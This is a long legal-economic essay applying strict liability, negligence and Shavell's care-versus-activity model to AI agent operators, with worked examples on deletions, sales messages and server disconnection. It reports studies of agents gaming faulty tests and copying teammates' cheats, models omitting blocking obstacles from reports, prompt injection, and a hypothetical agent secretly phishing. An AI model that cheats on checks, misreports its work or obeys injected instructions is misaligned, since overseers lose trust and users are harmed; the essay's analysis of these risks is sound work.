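On the evening of 22 November 1967, a trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of petrol broke away from its truck on a slip road in Olympia, Washington, crashed through a fence and landed on the street below. Carol House, a 17-year-old driving home, ran into the pool of petrol and died in the fire. At the trial, the haulage company showed that the driver had inspected the trailer before setting out, that mechanics serviced it regularly and that it had covered less than a third of its expected life. It also presented evidence that both main springs had broken under stress that no inspection could have predicted. The jury cleared the driver and the company.

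The state's highest court overturned the verdict and imposed strict liability. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, Hale (1972) reasoned that care cannot protect the public from hidden flaws in the metal, defects in the road or the negligence of other people. He also argued that a petrol fire is likely to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A good deal of evidence survived in this case, including the broken springs and service records, so Hale was relying on what such fires usually do.

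Posner was more cautious because acrylonitrile, which could also explode and destroy evidence, had not done so at Blue Island, and he preferred to wait for a case in which it had. Waiting avoids imposing a stricter rule for a problem that may never arise. But firms choose their precautions before an accident, when they know only that some accidents will destroy the evidence. If a firm expects that victims will be unable to prove negligence in half of the accidents its carelessness causes, the threat of a negligence suit is only half as strong as it should be.

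Courts can also remedy missing evidence through *res ipsa loquitur*, without imposing strict liability. Simons argues that if the aim is to make negligence work properly, a court should let the jury infer carelessness or make the defendant disprove it, rather than exclude evidence of care altogether. Hale had himself ruled that the jury in Olympia should have been told it could draw such an inference. The hidden flaws are therefore his better reason for strict liability, and they are a risk that remains after reasonable care.

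Posner accepted that a petrol truck might differ from a tank car, because roads have so many hazards that a serious danger could plausibly remain however well the driver drives. The two judges therefore agreed that residual risk matters and disagreed mostly about how much there was. Neither cited the most helpful figure, the accident rate for careful carriers.

### Whose care, and how much of it

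Hale counted other people's negligence among the dangers that remain despite reasonable care. The Third Restatement counts only the risk that remains when "all actors" are careful, so a crash caused by another driver's carelessness would not count towards a tanker's residual risk. Hale's colleague Justice Rosellini took a view closer to the Third Restatement's. He agreed with strict liability in House's case but would not have applied it if a negligent driver had hit the truck. Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, however, once a court has classed an activity as abnormally dangerous, the defendant is strictly liable even if a stranger's unexpected carelessness caused the harm.

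The risk an AI agent poses depends on how carefully its developer, operator and user behave, and sometimes on outsiders with bad intentions. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, a fraudster hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. An operator whose agent reads messages from strangers should include such attacks in the residual risk, because assuming that everyone behaves reasonably would put the risk of them at zero. The operator is in much the same position as the Alaskan explosives companies, which were held liable for what thieves did.

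The residual risk also depends on the standard of care. Posner remarked in passing that due care essentially means average care. Under that standard, if most operators never test their backups, the loss of a database through an untested backup is part of the residual risk. Under the Hand formula it is not, because a test would have taken little effort and prevented the loss, so skipping it was negligent. The two standards may agree fairly well in an old industry such as rail freight, where firms have had a long time to learn which precautions are worth taking. Operators of AI agents have had only a few years, so average practice is a poor guide and will tend to make the residual risk look larger than it needs to be.

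### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis are among the few autonomous systems with a long enough record to measure what goes wrong when all the usual precautions are in place. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which leaves 18 for every 100 that people would have had.

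This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. It is weaker evidence about residual risk in the legal sense, because the legal test assumes reasonable care, and the human drivers in the comparison presumably include some who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that 60 of the 100 human crashes happened because the driver was careless. Careful drivers would then have had 40, and Waymo's cars would have had 55% fewer crashes than them. That is still a large advantage, but a court or regulator would need to know whether a figure compares the cars with all drivers or only with careful ones.

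The percentage also does not show how many of the remaining 18 crashes a further precaution could prevent, or what that precaution would cost. A count of injury crashes leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, even though such behaviour adds to expected harm. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so the episode would not have added to its crash count.

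The same problem would arise if a firm found that its office agent sent fewer payments to the wrong account than its employees did. That would be a good reason to give the agent the job, but the firm would still have to decide separately whether the agent should ask before each payment, because a check that costs one dollar might catch many of the remaining errors.

### A wrongful deletion and a wrongful disclosure

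Suppose an agent manages a firm's customer records. Each time it deletes old files, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it deletes the wrong ones. Each time it sends a document outside the firm, there is the same chance that it discloses confidential records. Either mistake causes a $200,000 loss. The firm can keep a tested backup of the files and have an employee review each document before it goes out.

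| | Deletion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error without precautions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss without precautions | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Raw danger per action | $200 | $200 |
| Precaution | Tested backup | Review by an employee |
| Effect of the precaution | Loss falls to $5,000 | Chance falls to 1 in 2,000 |
| Residual risk per action | $5 | $100 |

The two actions are equally dangerous to begin with, but they belong in different tiers. The backup keeps the harm from an error small, without making errors rarer or requiring anyone's approval. The agent can therefore delete files under "run and report", where the report allows someone to notice a mistake and restore the files. Disclosure belongs under "ask first" if a review costs less than the $100 of expected harm it removes.

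Even with the review, a disclosure carries twenty times the residual risk of a deletion. To reduce that risk further, the firm may have to change the activity itself, as Posner thought strict liability would encourage. For example, it could keep confidential records away from any agent that writes to outsiders, or let the agent send documents only to addresses on a fixed list. As with the harm that remained after the first safety barrier, the liability rule determines who bears the remaining $100, the firm or the customers whose records leaked.

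The $5 figure assumes that the backup works. If an untested backup fails one time in ten, the expected harm of a deletion is $24.50. If the agent's credentials also give it access to the backup, a single mistake can destroy both copies, and the expected harm can rise back to $200.

### Which agent errors respond to care

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 was mostly preventable with reasonable care. If the company had kept the access token out of the agent's reach, or used one that could not delete storage volumes, the agent's bad decision would not have caused the deletion. These are maintenance measures, like tightening the nuts on a tank car. So are spending limits and separate backups, and none of these measures relies on the model's judgment.

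Errors of judgment are harder to remove. Different training or better instructions can make them rarer, but one kind may become more common as another declines. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions but did not eliminate them. Such omissions matter to an operator who relies on "run and report", because that tier depends on the quality of the reports.

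Some obvious precautions do little to reduce risk. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated on a task when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat, as a careful supervisor would, gave little protection.

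The disclosure example assumes that an employee reviews each document closely enough to catch half of the mistakes. Someone who lets the agent run without approvals, as experienced Claude Code users often do, would catch none of them through review. An operator should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for instance by including a few documents with known mistakes, before it assumes that review halves the risk.

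If neither instructions nor reviewers can reduce the error rate enough, an operator can still change the conditions in which the agent works. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Keeping agents apart therefore looks more promising than correcting them, but some will still cheat, so the operator also has to limit which files and accounts each agent can reach.

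## How often the activity is carried out

The $100 of residual risk in the disclosure example applies to each document. If the agent sends one reviewed document a week, the expected harm is about $5,200 a year. If it sends a hundred a week, the expected harm rises to $520,000 a year, even though the employee reviews each document just as carefully. Under negligence law, the firm's liability depends mainly on the review, whereas strict liability also gives the firm a reason to consider how many documents the agent sends.

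### Care and activity level

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, built the standard economic model of this difference. For a driver, keeping to a safe speed is taking care, and the number of miles driven is the activity level. When deciding whether to go for a drive on a whim, a careful driver liable only for negligence considers the pleasure of the trip but not its small expected cost to pedestrians.

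Let *x* be the amount someone spends on care each time, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that care, and *h* the harm if one happens. Let *z* be the number of times they carry out the activity and *u*(*z*) their total benefit from it, where each repetition adds less than the one before. The net gain to everyone is

*u*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*).

The sum in brackets is the full cost of one occasion: care plus expected harm. The best level of care, *x*₀, makes that sum as small as possible, like the single barrier in the blasting example. The best activity level, *z*₀, is the point where one more repetition brings a benefit equal to its full cost:

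*u*′(*z*₀) = *x*₀ + *p*(*x*₀)*h*.

Someone who is strictly liable pays for both the care and the harm. Their private gain is therefore the same formula as the gain to everyone, and they choose *x*₀ and *z*₀ without any instruction from a court. Under negligence, someone who takes care *x*₀ pays no damages. They maximise *u*(*z*) − *z**x*₀ instead, and carry on until

*u*′(*z*) = *x*₀.

Under this rule, the person takes the right amount of care but repeats the activity too often, continuing even when the benefit of another repetition is less than the burden of care plus the expected harm. The excess matters more when the residual risk *p*(*x*₀)*h* is larger, as Shavell noted in his 2005 survey. If care removed all the risk, the person would stop at the right point.

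Businesses have the same incentive through their prices. Careful taxi firms that owe nothing to injured pedestrians can leave the cost of those injuries out of their fares, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability would raise each fare by the ride's expected harm.

### Five thousand sales messages

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to send sales messages to strangers. Reasonable care costs $0.50 a message and means checking each message for false claims and each address against a list of people who have asked not to be contacted. Even with these checks, each message does $3 of expected harm to its recipient, mostly by wasting their time but occasionally because they act on a mistake the check missed. The firm contacts its best prospects first, so each block of 1,000 messages is worth less than the one before.

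| Block of 1,000 | Value per message | Firm's gain from the block under negligence | Society's gain from the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $9,500 | $6,500 |
| Second | $6 | $5,500 | $2,500 |
| Third | $4 | $3,500 | $500 |
| Fourth | $2 | $1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Fifth | $1 | $500 | −$2,500 |

Under negligence, the firm sends all 5,000 messages, because even in the last block, a message is worth more to the firm than the $0.50 spent on care. The firm gains $20,500, recipients lose $15,000, and society gains $5,500. Under strict liability, each message costs the firm $3.50, so it stops after 3,000 and society gains $9,500. The 2,000 messages it doesn't send would have been worth $3,000 to the firm but would have cost $7,000 in care and harm.

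A court that cannot control the volume directly can still influence it by demanding more care than would otherwise be sensible. Shavell showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best standard of care for a negligence rule is therefore higher than *x*₀. Suppose a second check costs $1 a message and removes only $0.80 of harm, so it would not be required under the Hand formula. If courts required it anyway, care would cost the firm $1.50 a message, the fifth block would no longer be profitable, and society's gain would rise from $5,500 to $7,200. That is still well short of $9,500, and the firm wastes money on the second check.

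A negligence rule can also lead people to do too little of an activity. The law review article *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* argues that parties sometimes restrict their activity strategically. This could happen, for example, when a precaution has a fixed price. Suppose a $10,000 filter would remove all the remaining harm, however many messages a firm sends. A firm that sends 5,000 messages would be negligent without the filter, because the filter would prevent $15,000 of harm. At 3,300 messages the filter would prevent only $9,900, so the firm can avoid buying it by staying just below the volume at which the harm prevented equals the price. Society would be better off with the filter and all 5,000 messages, for a gain of $10,500. An office rule that requires a costly safeguard only above a certain volume creates the same incentive.

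### When victims also choose how much to do

Pedestrians can also reduce accidents by walking less. Under negligence, they bear the losses that careful drivers cause, so they have a reason to limit their walking, but drivers drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers drive the right amount but pedestrians walk too much. This happens even if the law denies compensation to careless pedestrians, because careful ones still expect full compensation.

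Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. For example, drivers drive the right amount only if they bear the whole loss from each accident, and pedestrians walk the right amount only if they bear the whole loss too. A payment from one to the other cannot make both bear it. Strict liability is therefore better only when limiting injurers' activity matters more than limiting victims' activity.

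Negligence can therefore be the better rule. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent places orders so valuable that the firm would place them under any liability rule. A supplier could open another automated order line, which would earn it $1 a day but expose it to $3 a day in losses from mistaken orders that the firm could not prevent with reasonable care. If the firm has to pay for those losses, the supplier opens the line. Under negligence the supplier bears them itself, so it does not open the line, and society avoids a net loss of $2 a day.

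Shavell uses this comparison to explain why the law applies strict liability to wild animals and ultrahazardous activities. Keeping a tiger is unusual, risky and easy to single out, while the neighbours are living their normal lives. The sales messages fit this pattern fairly well, since having an email address is part of ordinary life and nobody would want people to give theirs up.

When the people injured are customers rather than strangers, how often the activity is carried out depends on whether they know the risk. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account, so they eat out the right number of times even under a negligence rule. Diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often, and strict liability corrects that by adding the expected losses to the bill. It works less well for durable goods such as power lawnmowers, because the price covers average losses but does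 not rise each time the owner mows the lawn.

A flat subscription for an AI agent has a similar weakness. If a developer pays for the harm its agents do and recovers the money through a fixed monthly fee, a user who runs the agent a thousand times pays no more than one who runs it ten times. The cost affects how often the agent runs only if it reaches whoever decides that, usually the operator or the user.

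No liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right incentives. Shavell pointed out that negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity does, because the injurer pays the state and victims still bear their own losses. The tax on the sales messages would be $3 each. A tax would also work where lawsuits do not, since few people would sue over a few dollars' worth of wasted time.

### Can care and activity be separated?

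Shavell's result depends on courts ignoring how often someone does an activity when they define reasonable care. He thought they did so because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, and might struggle even to find out how many that person had driven. An agent's log solves the second problem, since it can show exactly how many messages the agent sent. But a court would still have to decide how many it should have sent, and the log doesn't show what each additional message was worth to the firm.

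Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, objected that American courts regulate activity far more than economists had recognised. According to Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, Gilles argued that courts can develop general rules about whether particular activities are reasonable and when, where and how much people may do them. He also pointed out that care and activity level overlap when an activity has a close substitute. Someone who cycles to work instead of driving is driving less, but you could equally say they are taking a precaution.

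Dari Mattiacci, an economist of law, goes further and argues that the distinction between care and activity level always fails. A cyclist can ride home on a long, safe track or a short, dangerous highway. Taking the highway less often reduces an activity, but it is also a precaution that takes time. He proposes to call a measure "care" if courts examine it when deciding whether someone was negligent, and "activity level" if they do not. Whether courts examine a measure should depend on how much it costs to check and how much harm it prevents.

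The last 2,000 sales messages can likewise be redescribed as a failure to filter out poor prospects. Filtering them out would cost the firm $3,000 in lost value but save $1,000 in checks, so the burden is $2,000. That is less than the $6,000 of harm it would prevent, so the firm was negligent under the Hand formula to send them. A court that reasoned this way would lead the firm to send 3,000 messages, the same number as under strict liability.

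This objection is serious for the labels but less so for the model. Under negligence, a careful person has too little reason to get right anything that a court doesn't examine. Shavell made the same point about research into safety technology, which firms will underfund if courts never ask about it. The practical question is whether the court could have learned that those last messages were worth only $1 or $2 each.

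### Is releasing an unpredictable model careless?

Two American law professors disagree about this for AI developers. Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability since at least 2024. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth its risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI, checking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all.

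Weil takes this further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". For these failures, no court could name a precaution the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

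Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Releasing a model despite a substantial risk of harmful behaviour can count as too much activity, but he finds it more natural to call it a lack of care in developing and releasing the model. Even if the release is treated as a matter of activity, courts can hold that carrying on the activity was itself negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there.

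Ramakrishnan accepts that if a truck driver takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, few judges would let a jury find the extra miles negligent. But he attributes this partly to social norms, which tolerate the ordinary risks of driving and do not similarly tolerate the release of a dangerous AI system. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. The developers all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions.

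The drug and cricket cases show that negligence can reach a decision to go ahead at all, so Weil's claim that it has no purchase is too strong. They are less helpful for a model that does far more good than harm but still injures some people. A court that finds its release reasonable leaves those people without compensation, and the developer with little reason to count them when it decides how widely to deploy the model. The developers' court filings also fit Weil's prediction quite well, since arguments about precautions are what he expects courts to hear. (Ramakrishnan has another reason for preferring negligence, which is that AI also benefits people who do not pay for it.)

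The disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan matters most for conduct that nobody would defend. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill with such cases in mind. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly sends phishing emails to steal people's identities. If neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen this, the bill would make the developer liable without proof that it had failed to take a particular precaution. Ramakrishnan would instead let a jury infer negligence from a sufficiently clear malfunction. Either approach could compensate phishing victims, but both do little about an agent that sends 5,000 honest sales messages, each acceptable on its own, when it should have sent only 3,000.

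### Budgets, rate limits and charges

Labour costs used to limit this kind of excess, but an agent can write each additional message for almost nothing. If an employee wrote each message by hand at a cost of $3, the firm would stop after the third block even under negligence, because messages in the fourth are worth only $2 each.

That limit is still needed even if an employee must approve each message. Message 4,500 is polite and accurate, goes to someone who has not opted out, and is worth slightly more to the firm than it costs, so the employee reviewing it has no reason to refuse it. Approval slows the agent down, but only while people read what they approve.

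To control volume, the firm needs a rule about totals. It could give the agent a budget of 3,000 messages or charge the sales department $3 per message. Both produce the best result in the example, but the firm has to know what each block is worth to set the budget, while it needs only an estimate of the harm to set the charge. If the fourth block turned out to be worth $5 a message, a department facing the charge would send it, but under a fixed budget the firm would miss a gain of $1,500.

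A charge is much less useful when the agent malfunctions. An agent stuck in a loop could send 100,000 messages before the sales manager saw the bill, while a budget would stop it at 3,000. A rate limit restricts how much can go wrong before someone notices. If the agent can send 100 messages an hour and an employee reads its report every four hours, a faulty template reaches at most 400 people between reports. The "run and report" tier is therefore much safer with a rate limit.

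The agents working on the job should also share one budget. If each agent has its own allowance of 3,000 messages, an operator who divides the work among ten agents has allowed 30,000.

### Errors that spread between agents

In Shavell's model, doubling an activity doubles its expected harm. He noted that his main results do not depend on this assumption, but the size of the right budget does. The assumption is reasonable when agents make mistakes independently, but fails when one agent's mistake makes others more likely to make the same one.

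Vaid's experiments on cheating show how this can happen. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

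Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In these teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a team of 16, about one agent would cheat if each acted independently at the solo rate, but about fifteen would if all of them had seen an accepted cheat.

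In the opening round, when the file was still empty and gave agents no example of cheating to copy, 133 of 408 team agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents that received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. Team size alone had little effect. In teams of 256 with an empty file, 2 of 159 agents cheated.

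To test how cheating spreads in a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% after three rounds. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

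These experiments are strong evidence that agents' errors can depend on one another, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

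One experiment tested something close to approval of each action. An AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This did not contain the total number of cheats, because the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there went on to cheat.

An operator therefore needs limits on the whole group of agents that can read one another's work, as well as on each agent. Early intervention also matters. In one experiment with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Once the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the file, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

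Restarting agents may help too. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents with no such history. An operator could pause every agent after one confirmed violation anywhere in the group, then restart the work with fresh agents and a clean file. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it.

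## The value of the activity

The sales messages in the earlier example benefited only the firm that sent them, but many risky activities also benefit people who pay nothing for them. These gains are called externalised benefits. For example, a railway makes land near its stations more valuable, and a firm that stops a virus on its own network protects firms it has never dealt with. Judges and scholars have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether the law should treat a dangerous activity more leniently because it has such benefits.

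### Section 520(f) and its removal

Under Section 520(f), the last of the Second Restatement's six factors, an activity's value to the community weighs against strict liability. In the official comment's example, a court might treat a cement works as normal in a town whose economy depends on it, even though the dust could do serious harm.

Another comment in the same Restatement, quoted by Simons, justifies strict liability on the ground that a dangerous enterprise must "pay its way by compensating for the harm it causes". The two comments are hard to reconcile, because a cement works that supports a whole town should be better able than most enterprises to pay for the harm it causes.

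The Third Restatement uses an activity's value to decide whether the activity is negligent, but no longer to decide who pays for the harm. Suppose one firm blasts rock for a hospital and another for a casino, and each cracks the wall of a nearby house. If value affected who pays, the hospital's neighbour would have a weaker claim than the casino's, even though the walls cost the same to repair and neither neighbour chose the project.

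In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), Minnesota's highest court treated whether an act was reasonable and who should pay for the damage as separate questions. During a storm, a crew kept a steamship tied to someone else's dock, and the waves damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly but still made the shipowner pay. According to Simons, the owner had to pay because it benefited privately, saving its own ship at the dock owner's expense. By contrast, someone who sacrifices another person's property to save the public owes nothing.

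Who receives a benefit can therefore matter even where its size does not. Blasting, for example, may be worth millions and still mainly benefit the firm that does it. Simons admits that this distinction is hard to draw, because cheaper buildings eventually benefit almost everyone. In *The Domain of Torts*, Stein (2017) bases a general theory on a similar distinction, arguing that accident liability rules depend on whether the injurer sought a private or a public benefit.

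Removing factor (f) probably changed few outcomes, since judges, as Boston found, had mostly looked at whether care could control the risk.

### The haystack and the boiler

In the English case *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a haystack. The engine's owner had to pay for the damage even though nobody had been careless. According to the judgment, which Ramakrishnan quotes, if the earnings from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it does, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". If an engine earned £150 and burned £120 worth of hay, its owner could pay the farmers and keep £30. If it earned only £100 and did the same damage, there would be a net loss of £20. Strict liability would put that loss on the owner and drive him out of business, so a judge would not have to assess the value of steam engines.

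This argument works as long as the owner's earnings reflect everything the engine is worth. Seven years earlier, New York's highest court had looked beyond earnings in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), where a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. The court required proof of negligence, reasoning that civilisation demands factories, machinery and railways, and that the neighbour is compensated "by the general good, in which he shares" (quoted in Hylton, 2024, *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*). This is a weak reason for leaving the neighbour unpaid, because people whose property was undamaged share in the general good just as much.

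### Benefits that the injurer cannot collect

A better argument for counting value concerns incentives. If people have to pay for all the harm an activity does but receive only part of the benefit, they will do too little of it. *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (Hylton, 2008) therefore makes the choice between strict liability and negligence depend partly on how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, extend to outsiders.

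Shavell's model of activity levels needs only one more term to show this. Let *b* be the benefit that each repetition gives to outsiders. The best activity level is now the point where

*u*′(*z*) + *b* = *x*₀ + *p*(*x*₀)*h*.

A strictly liable person pays for care and harm but does not collect the outside benefit *b*, so they do too little of the activity. A careful person under negligence ignores both *b* and the outside harm *p*(*x*₀)*h*. If the two are equal, the mistakes cancel out and the person does the right amount. If the harm is larger, they do too much, and if the benefit is larger, they do too little.

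Hylton, in *Duty in Tort Law*, matches legal rules to the balance between an activity's external harm and its external benefit. Strict liability works like a tax and suits activities whose harm far exceeds their benefit. Negligence does not change how much of an activity people do, which is right when harm and benefit roughly balance. When the benefit is far larger, a court can subsidise the activity by removing the duty of care, which spares people the burden of being careful. The law also favours rescue. Since an 1871 decision in New York, an injured rescuer can lose a claim for damages by being reckless, but not merely by being careless of their own safety.

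Hylton offers this as an explanation of what courts do. Residual risk alone cannot explain why strict liability is limited to certain activities, because almost everything, including driving, carries some risk even after reasonable care. Hylton argues that driving also brings outsiders considerable benefits, whereas a lion in a back garden endangers the neighbours and benefits them little. Some courts have applied negligence rather than strict liability to zoos, which Hylton attributes to the zoos' public benefits.

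However, the zoo cases are mixed evidence. If public value were the reason for the lighter rule, the rule should apply to claims by the zoo's neighbours as well as its visitors, but the Third Restatement applies it only to claims by visitors.

*Rickards v Lothian* (1913) is also open to two readings. A malicious intruder made a fourth-floor bathroom overflow, and the water ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The court refused to hold the building's manager strictly liable. Hylton attributes the decision to the social benefits of a water supply, while Shavell attributes it to the low risk of an ordinary bathroom. The court cited both increased danger and the general benefit of the community, so the judgment does not show which mattered more.

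### Disconnecting a server

Suppose a firm operates an agent that monitors its network and can disconnect a server when it suspects an attack. On average, a disconnection saves the operator $50, after the cost of reasonable care, and other firms $100 by stopping the attack from spreading. But customers of an unrelated business rely on the server, and they lose an average of $80, mostly because of false alarms. Only the benefit to other firms is different in the second column.

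| | Other firms gain $100 | Other firms gain $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's gain | $50 | $50 |
| Expected harm to customers after care | $80 | $80 |
| Net gain to everyone | $70 | −$20 |
| Operator's result under negligence | $50, so the agent disconnects | $50, so the agent disconnects |
| Operator's result under strict liability | −$30, so it does not | −$30, so it does not |

Strict liability prevents a worthwhile action in the first column, while negligence permits an action in the second that isn't worth doing. The right decision depends on whether other firms gain more than $30, but neither rule gives the operator a reason to find out.

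The table is based on the assumption that, under negligence, a court considers only how carefully the agent disconnected the server. A court could also consider whether disconnecting it was reasonable at all. It would then find the operator negligent in the second column but not in the first, and negligence would produce the right decision in both. To judge that, the court would have to know whether other firms stood to gain $100 or $10.

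### Could a subsidy solve the problem?

Shavell accepts that strict liability on its own discourages activities that benefit outsiders. In one of his examples, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and gives third parties $1,000 of benefits, so the firm should pay $4,000. It pays $5,000 under strict liability, which is $1,000 too much, and nothing under negligence, which is $4,000 too little. If demand for blasting falls linearly as the price rises, the rule with the smaller error causes less waste, so strict liability is better whenever the outside benefit is less than half the harm.

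His solution is to keep strict liability and pay the firm a subsidy equal to the outside benefit. This would work for the server, because the operator's gain or loss from disconnecting it would equal the net gain or loss to everyone. The operator would gain $70 with a $100 subsidy and lose $20 with a $10 subsidy. Weil has proposed the same approach for AI, using grants, tax credits and prizes.

Ramakrishnan replies that no realistic subsidy would affect the decisions that matter. For example, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model "clam up" far too often. A general grant of $10 million would not help, because the developer would keep the money whether or not the model answered. The subsidy would have to reward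 particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances. Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature is unlikely to create such a scheme and might lack the expertise to run it.

The server example supports him. A flat payment of more than $30 per disconnection makes the agent disconnect the server in both columns, and a smaller payment makes it leave the server connected in both. The agent chooses correctly in both columns only if the payment varies with the benefit to other firms.

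But Ramakrishnan's preferred rule needs similar information. He argues that if a developer is liable only for unjustified answers, its own interest matches society's "by hypothesis", but this assumes that courts can tell which answers were justified. For the medicine, a court would need to know how many people a frank answer helps and how many it harms, as would the administrator of a subsidy. Courts at least exist already, and they have to examine only the decisions that lead to lawsuits. However, they hear from the person the answer harmed and not from the many people it helped.

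Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and judges' mistakes can make developers too cautious even under negligence, and suggests that judges dismiss many weak claims early. His objection is convincing against a single subsidy for AI development, but it does not refute Shavell's claim about what would be best in principle or rule out smaller arrangements.

One such arrangement is a contract. Hylton emphasises the cost of bargaining, which is low when the people affected are few and know one another. Suppose ten firms share a network and each gains $10 when the operator disconnects an infected server, but the operator is strictly liable and loses $30. If each firm agrees in advance to pay $4 per disconnection, the operator comes out $10 ahead and each firm gains $6. If each firm would gain only $1, they would not pay enough to make the operator act, which is the right result because the operator's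 loss would exceed their combined gain. Such a contract is impossible with the millions of strangers who might one day ask an AI agent about a medicine.

Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as highly beneficial products that liability has probably driven from the market. After Congress shielded manufacturers from lawsuits, research flourished and several new vaccines appeared. However, Congress also created a compensation programme for injured patients, financed by a tax on each dose. The industry recovered even though this tax pays for much of the harm vaccines do. The manufacturers' main problem may have been that lawsuits were unpredictable. If so, a predictable charge would also threaten useful AI systems less than Ramakrishnan fears.

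### Whether the agent may act and who pays

The Third Restatement removed an activity's value from its test for strict liability, but that gives an operator no reason to ignore value when assigning action tiers, because a tier determines whether an agent may act, not who pays if the action goes wrong. The closest legal question is whether it is negligent to carry on an activity at all, and value still counts in deciding that. A firm can let its agent disconnect servers because doing so is useful and still compensate the customers who lose service, just as the shipowner paid for the damage to the dock.

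The answers to the two questions affect each other. In the first column of the table, an operator that has permission to disconnect the server but must pay for all the harm would lose $30 by disconnecting it. The operator will probably configure the agent to leave the server alone, however permissive the tier. Anyone who wants the agent to disconnect the server therefore has to address who pays for the harm as well as whether the action is permitted.

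Usefulness alone is a poor reason to let an agent act without approval. Suppose an agent prepares a $5,000 payment to a supplier who badly needs the money. If an employee can check the payment in a minute, the supplier still receives it and almost none of the benefit is lost. An action's great value should lower its tier only if waiting for approval would destroy some of that value. Value is a stronger argument against a complete ban, because a ban gives up the whole benefit.

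Operators also have to be careful about whose benefit they count. Almost any firm can claim that its work helps the public by lowering prices, as blasting does. An operator that cites a benefit to people outside the firm should be able to name those people and explain why they would lose the benefit if the agent had to ask for permission first.

### The cost of waiting

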